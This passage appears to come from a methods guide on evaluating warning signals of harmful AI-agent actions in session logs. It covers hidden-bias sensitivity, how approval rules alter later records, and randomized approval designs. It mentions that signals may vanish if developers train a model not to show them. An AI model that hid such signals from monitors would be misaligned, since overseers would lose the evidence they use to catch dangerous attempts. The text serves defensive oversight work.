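| 1.5 | 31 of 200 | 2.5 | 16 of 100 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 37 of 200 | 0.3 | 19 of 100 | 0.7 |

At a $\Gamma$ of 2, the split log yields about twice as many real signals, but still fewer than one on average. With 200 harms and 400 candidates, the analyst therefore can't expect to find signals that triple the risk and also withstand that much hidden bias. Recording the likely confounders, or testing a few signals with better comparison sessions, would be more productive.

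### Acting on a signal changes its record

Once an operator acts on a signal, later logs no longer show how often harm would have followed the signal without that action. The approval rule described earlier prevents two thirds of the harms in sessions with a signal, so the signal will look useless when the operator repeats the analysis a year later. If the operator then dropped the rule, the expected harms in those sessions would rise from 9 a year to 27.

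The record can also change in the opposite direction, making the signal look stronger, because people who approve commands look closely at the session and may notice damage that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The signal may also become rarer without any drop in harm if users stop typing "stop" because it triggers a long delay, or if developers train the model not to show the signal.

Intervening in response to a warning sign may itself do damage. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a model that predicted failures well on recorded runs lowered the success rate when it intervened, because it interrupted runs that would have succeeded. Nobody could have detected this from the recorded runs, since they included no interventions.

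The operator should therefore log each action along with the signal that prompted it. An earlier section suggested requiring approval in only a random half of the sessions with the signal. Over a year, about 14 harms would occur in the sessions without required approval and 4 or 5 in the sessions with it. A split of 14 to 4 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.015, but leaving half the sessions unprotected would allow about nine extra harms. Exempting only a tenth would allow about two, but with fewer than three harms expected in the exempt group, the comparison would provide very little evidence.

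A less harmful alternative is to require approval in all sessions with the signal and in a random sample of those without it. The operator can then compare how often people refuse a destructive command in each group. Refused commands are near misses, so this comparison shows whether the signal still precedes dangerous attempts, but not how many of those attempts would have caused harm.
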